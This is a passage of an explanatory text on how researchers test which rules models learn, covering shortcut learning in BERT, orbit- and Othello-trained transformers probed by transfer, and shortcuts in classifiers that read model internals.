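In both cases, BERT seems to have learned that every passive premise goes with one answer, so the examples meant to break one shortcut created another. The training did help somewhat on a different dataset. On its short comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow rose from 28% to 73%. On long comparisons, it rose only from 26% to 33%.

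Inoculation helps distinguish gaps in the data from limits of the model, but it doesn't show whether the original failure came from a shortcut or a lack of practice, because adding a few examples can repair both. Telling the two apart still requires the predicted wrong answer and the control.

### Testing what a model learns next

Sometimes two rules give the same output on every ordinary input and differ only in what else they can explain. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will go. Isaac Newton explained the same orbits with a law of gravity:

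F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that predicts positions perfectly could be using either approach.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested models by transfer. They trained a model on one task, gave it a few examples of a new task and looked at how it filled in the rest. If the model has organised its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities, it should easily learn quantities that depend on them.

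Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further on the gravitational force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits. Its predictions of the force at the remaining points were poor.

In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues trained the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a control, they fitted a simple method to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

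That control had an easier task than the transformer. The force depends on a planet's mass, but a small planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the transformer couldn't work out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by revealing the force at two moments in each test system. Two other results don't have this problem. In the solar-system test, they rescaled the forces so that the masses made no difference, and the transformer still did badly. A new model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses, also led to a wrong formula.

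The experiments are therefore good evidence that this transformer did not readily apply Newtonian mechanics to a new task. They are weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' further conclusion that it behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. A formula search run on bad predictions may return a different formula each time, even if the model applies no law.

They also tested models of the board game Othello. The transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but when it learned new tasks from 100 examples, it often failed to treat identical positions alike. It was also more likely to confuse two different positions if they allowed the same next moves. This shortcut makes sense because training to predict the next move rewards knowing which moves are legal. Even so, the model had learned something useful about the board. After more training on a new task, judging which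 colour had more pieces, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without the earlier training.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offered an explanation for the orbit result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each one its own token, so the model started with no information about which intervals were neighbours. In the trained model, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token had an R² of only about 0.86, and a model can't calculate distances without accurate positions. However, the model predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers may have represented them more accurately than its tokens did.

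Liu, Sanborn and colleagues then trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added. The number of past positions a model could use made a large difference to what they could read from its internal state:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They conclude that a short memory produces a Newtonian model, while a long memory produces a Keplerian one. The Keplerian model predicted positions more accurately, so anyone choosing between the two on prediction accuracy alone would have picked the model with the less general rule.

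The Newtonian half of this conclusion needs some caution. For a short time step Δt, the laws of motion imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

In these simulations, the acceleration is the force per unit of the planet's mass, so simple arithmetic can extract an approximate force from any internal state that contains the previous, current and next positions. A high R² therefore doesn't show that the model used the force to make its prediction. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues also used a simpler set-up, in which every sun had the same mass, and did not repeat the transfer test. Their result makes Kepler's ellipses a plausible account of what an orbit model learns, but it doesn't show that the original model would have passed the transfer test with different tokens.

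In every training sequence, a planet's positions all lie on one ellipse. A more direct probe would break this invariant by giving a simulated planet a sudden push halfway through the sequence, putting it on a new ellipse. The law of gravity still determines the correct path after the push. A model that predicts from the last two positions should recover almost at once, while one that fits an ellipse to the whole history should go wrong in a predictable direction.

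### Shortcuts in the classifiers that read models

Classifiers that read a model's internal state, like the one that detected missing premises, are also trained on examples, so they can learn shortcuts too.

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, encountered this while studying how models that read both images and text process diagrams. Each diagram had five coloured, lettered nodes. The models divide an image into small patches and keep an internal state for each. Yoshida and colleagues trained classifiers to name the colour of node A from the state at a single patch, and for some patches the classifiers were 100% accurate.

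The classifiers had only learned to output the colour at the patch. If node A is there, that colour is the right answer, whether or not the model has connected it with the letter A. The perfect score therefore did not show whether the model had identified node A. Other classifiers used shapes or positions in the same way.

To fix this, Yoshida and colleagues doubled the training set by adding diagrams with no node A, for which the correct answer was "none". Reporting the local colour is wrong on all of these diagrams, and the shortcut disappeared. In principle, a classifier could still detect that A is somewhere in the picture and then report the colour at the patch. Checking its answers at patches that show other nodes would reveal this.

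They then tested whether the model used the information. They replaced the model's internal state with an average at the patches where a classifier had done better than chance, and compared the effect with doing the same at an equal number of randomly chosen patches. In Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing the patches where the classifier succeeded reduced accuracy on questions about a node's shape by up to 55.7 percentage points more than replacing random ones. But the successful patches were mostly around node A, while many random patches would be blank background. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs the part of its state that depicts the node, but not that it uses the signal the classifier found.

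The classifiers also predicted the direction of an arrow between two nodes better than chance, but the model itself answered such questions correctly only 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The model's behavior therefore needs to be tested directly, even when a classifier succeeds.

### What a passed probe establishes

Passing a probe eliminates the rules that would have given a different answer. A model that passes the first parcel probe isn't just copying the last line, but it may still be picking the highest number. Running many probes also lets us estimate an upper bound on the model's failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of passing all n independent probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a model that passes all 300 probes it is given probably fails fewer than 1% of probes of that kind.

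The words "of that kind" matter because a generator produced the probes too, so all 300 might share a regularity that makes them easy, like the distracting sentence that always came last. Two probe sets built in different ways are therefore better evidence than one set twice as large.

A model can pass the probe by accident, as agents in CoinRun did when they ran into the coin on their way. Making the coin invisible exposed these accidental passes, and hiding the times in the delivery logs would do the same. A model that still names the right parcel more often than chance must be using something other than the times.

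A pass also means less if the model has trained on similar probes. HANS has been public since 2019, so a recent language model may have learned from its sentences or from discussions of them. New templates would be a fairer test, and they can change the result a lot, as BERT's 0% on the missing passives shows.

Passing also doesn't guarantee that the model will use the same rule everywhere, since some of the bracket models switched rules on unfamiliar strings. A model that passes may fail on larger inputs. For example, a two-layer transformer that gets two ten-node chains completely right is already at its nine-step limit, and can fail on a chain with eleven nodes.
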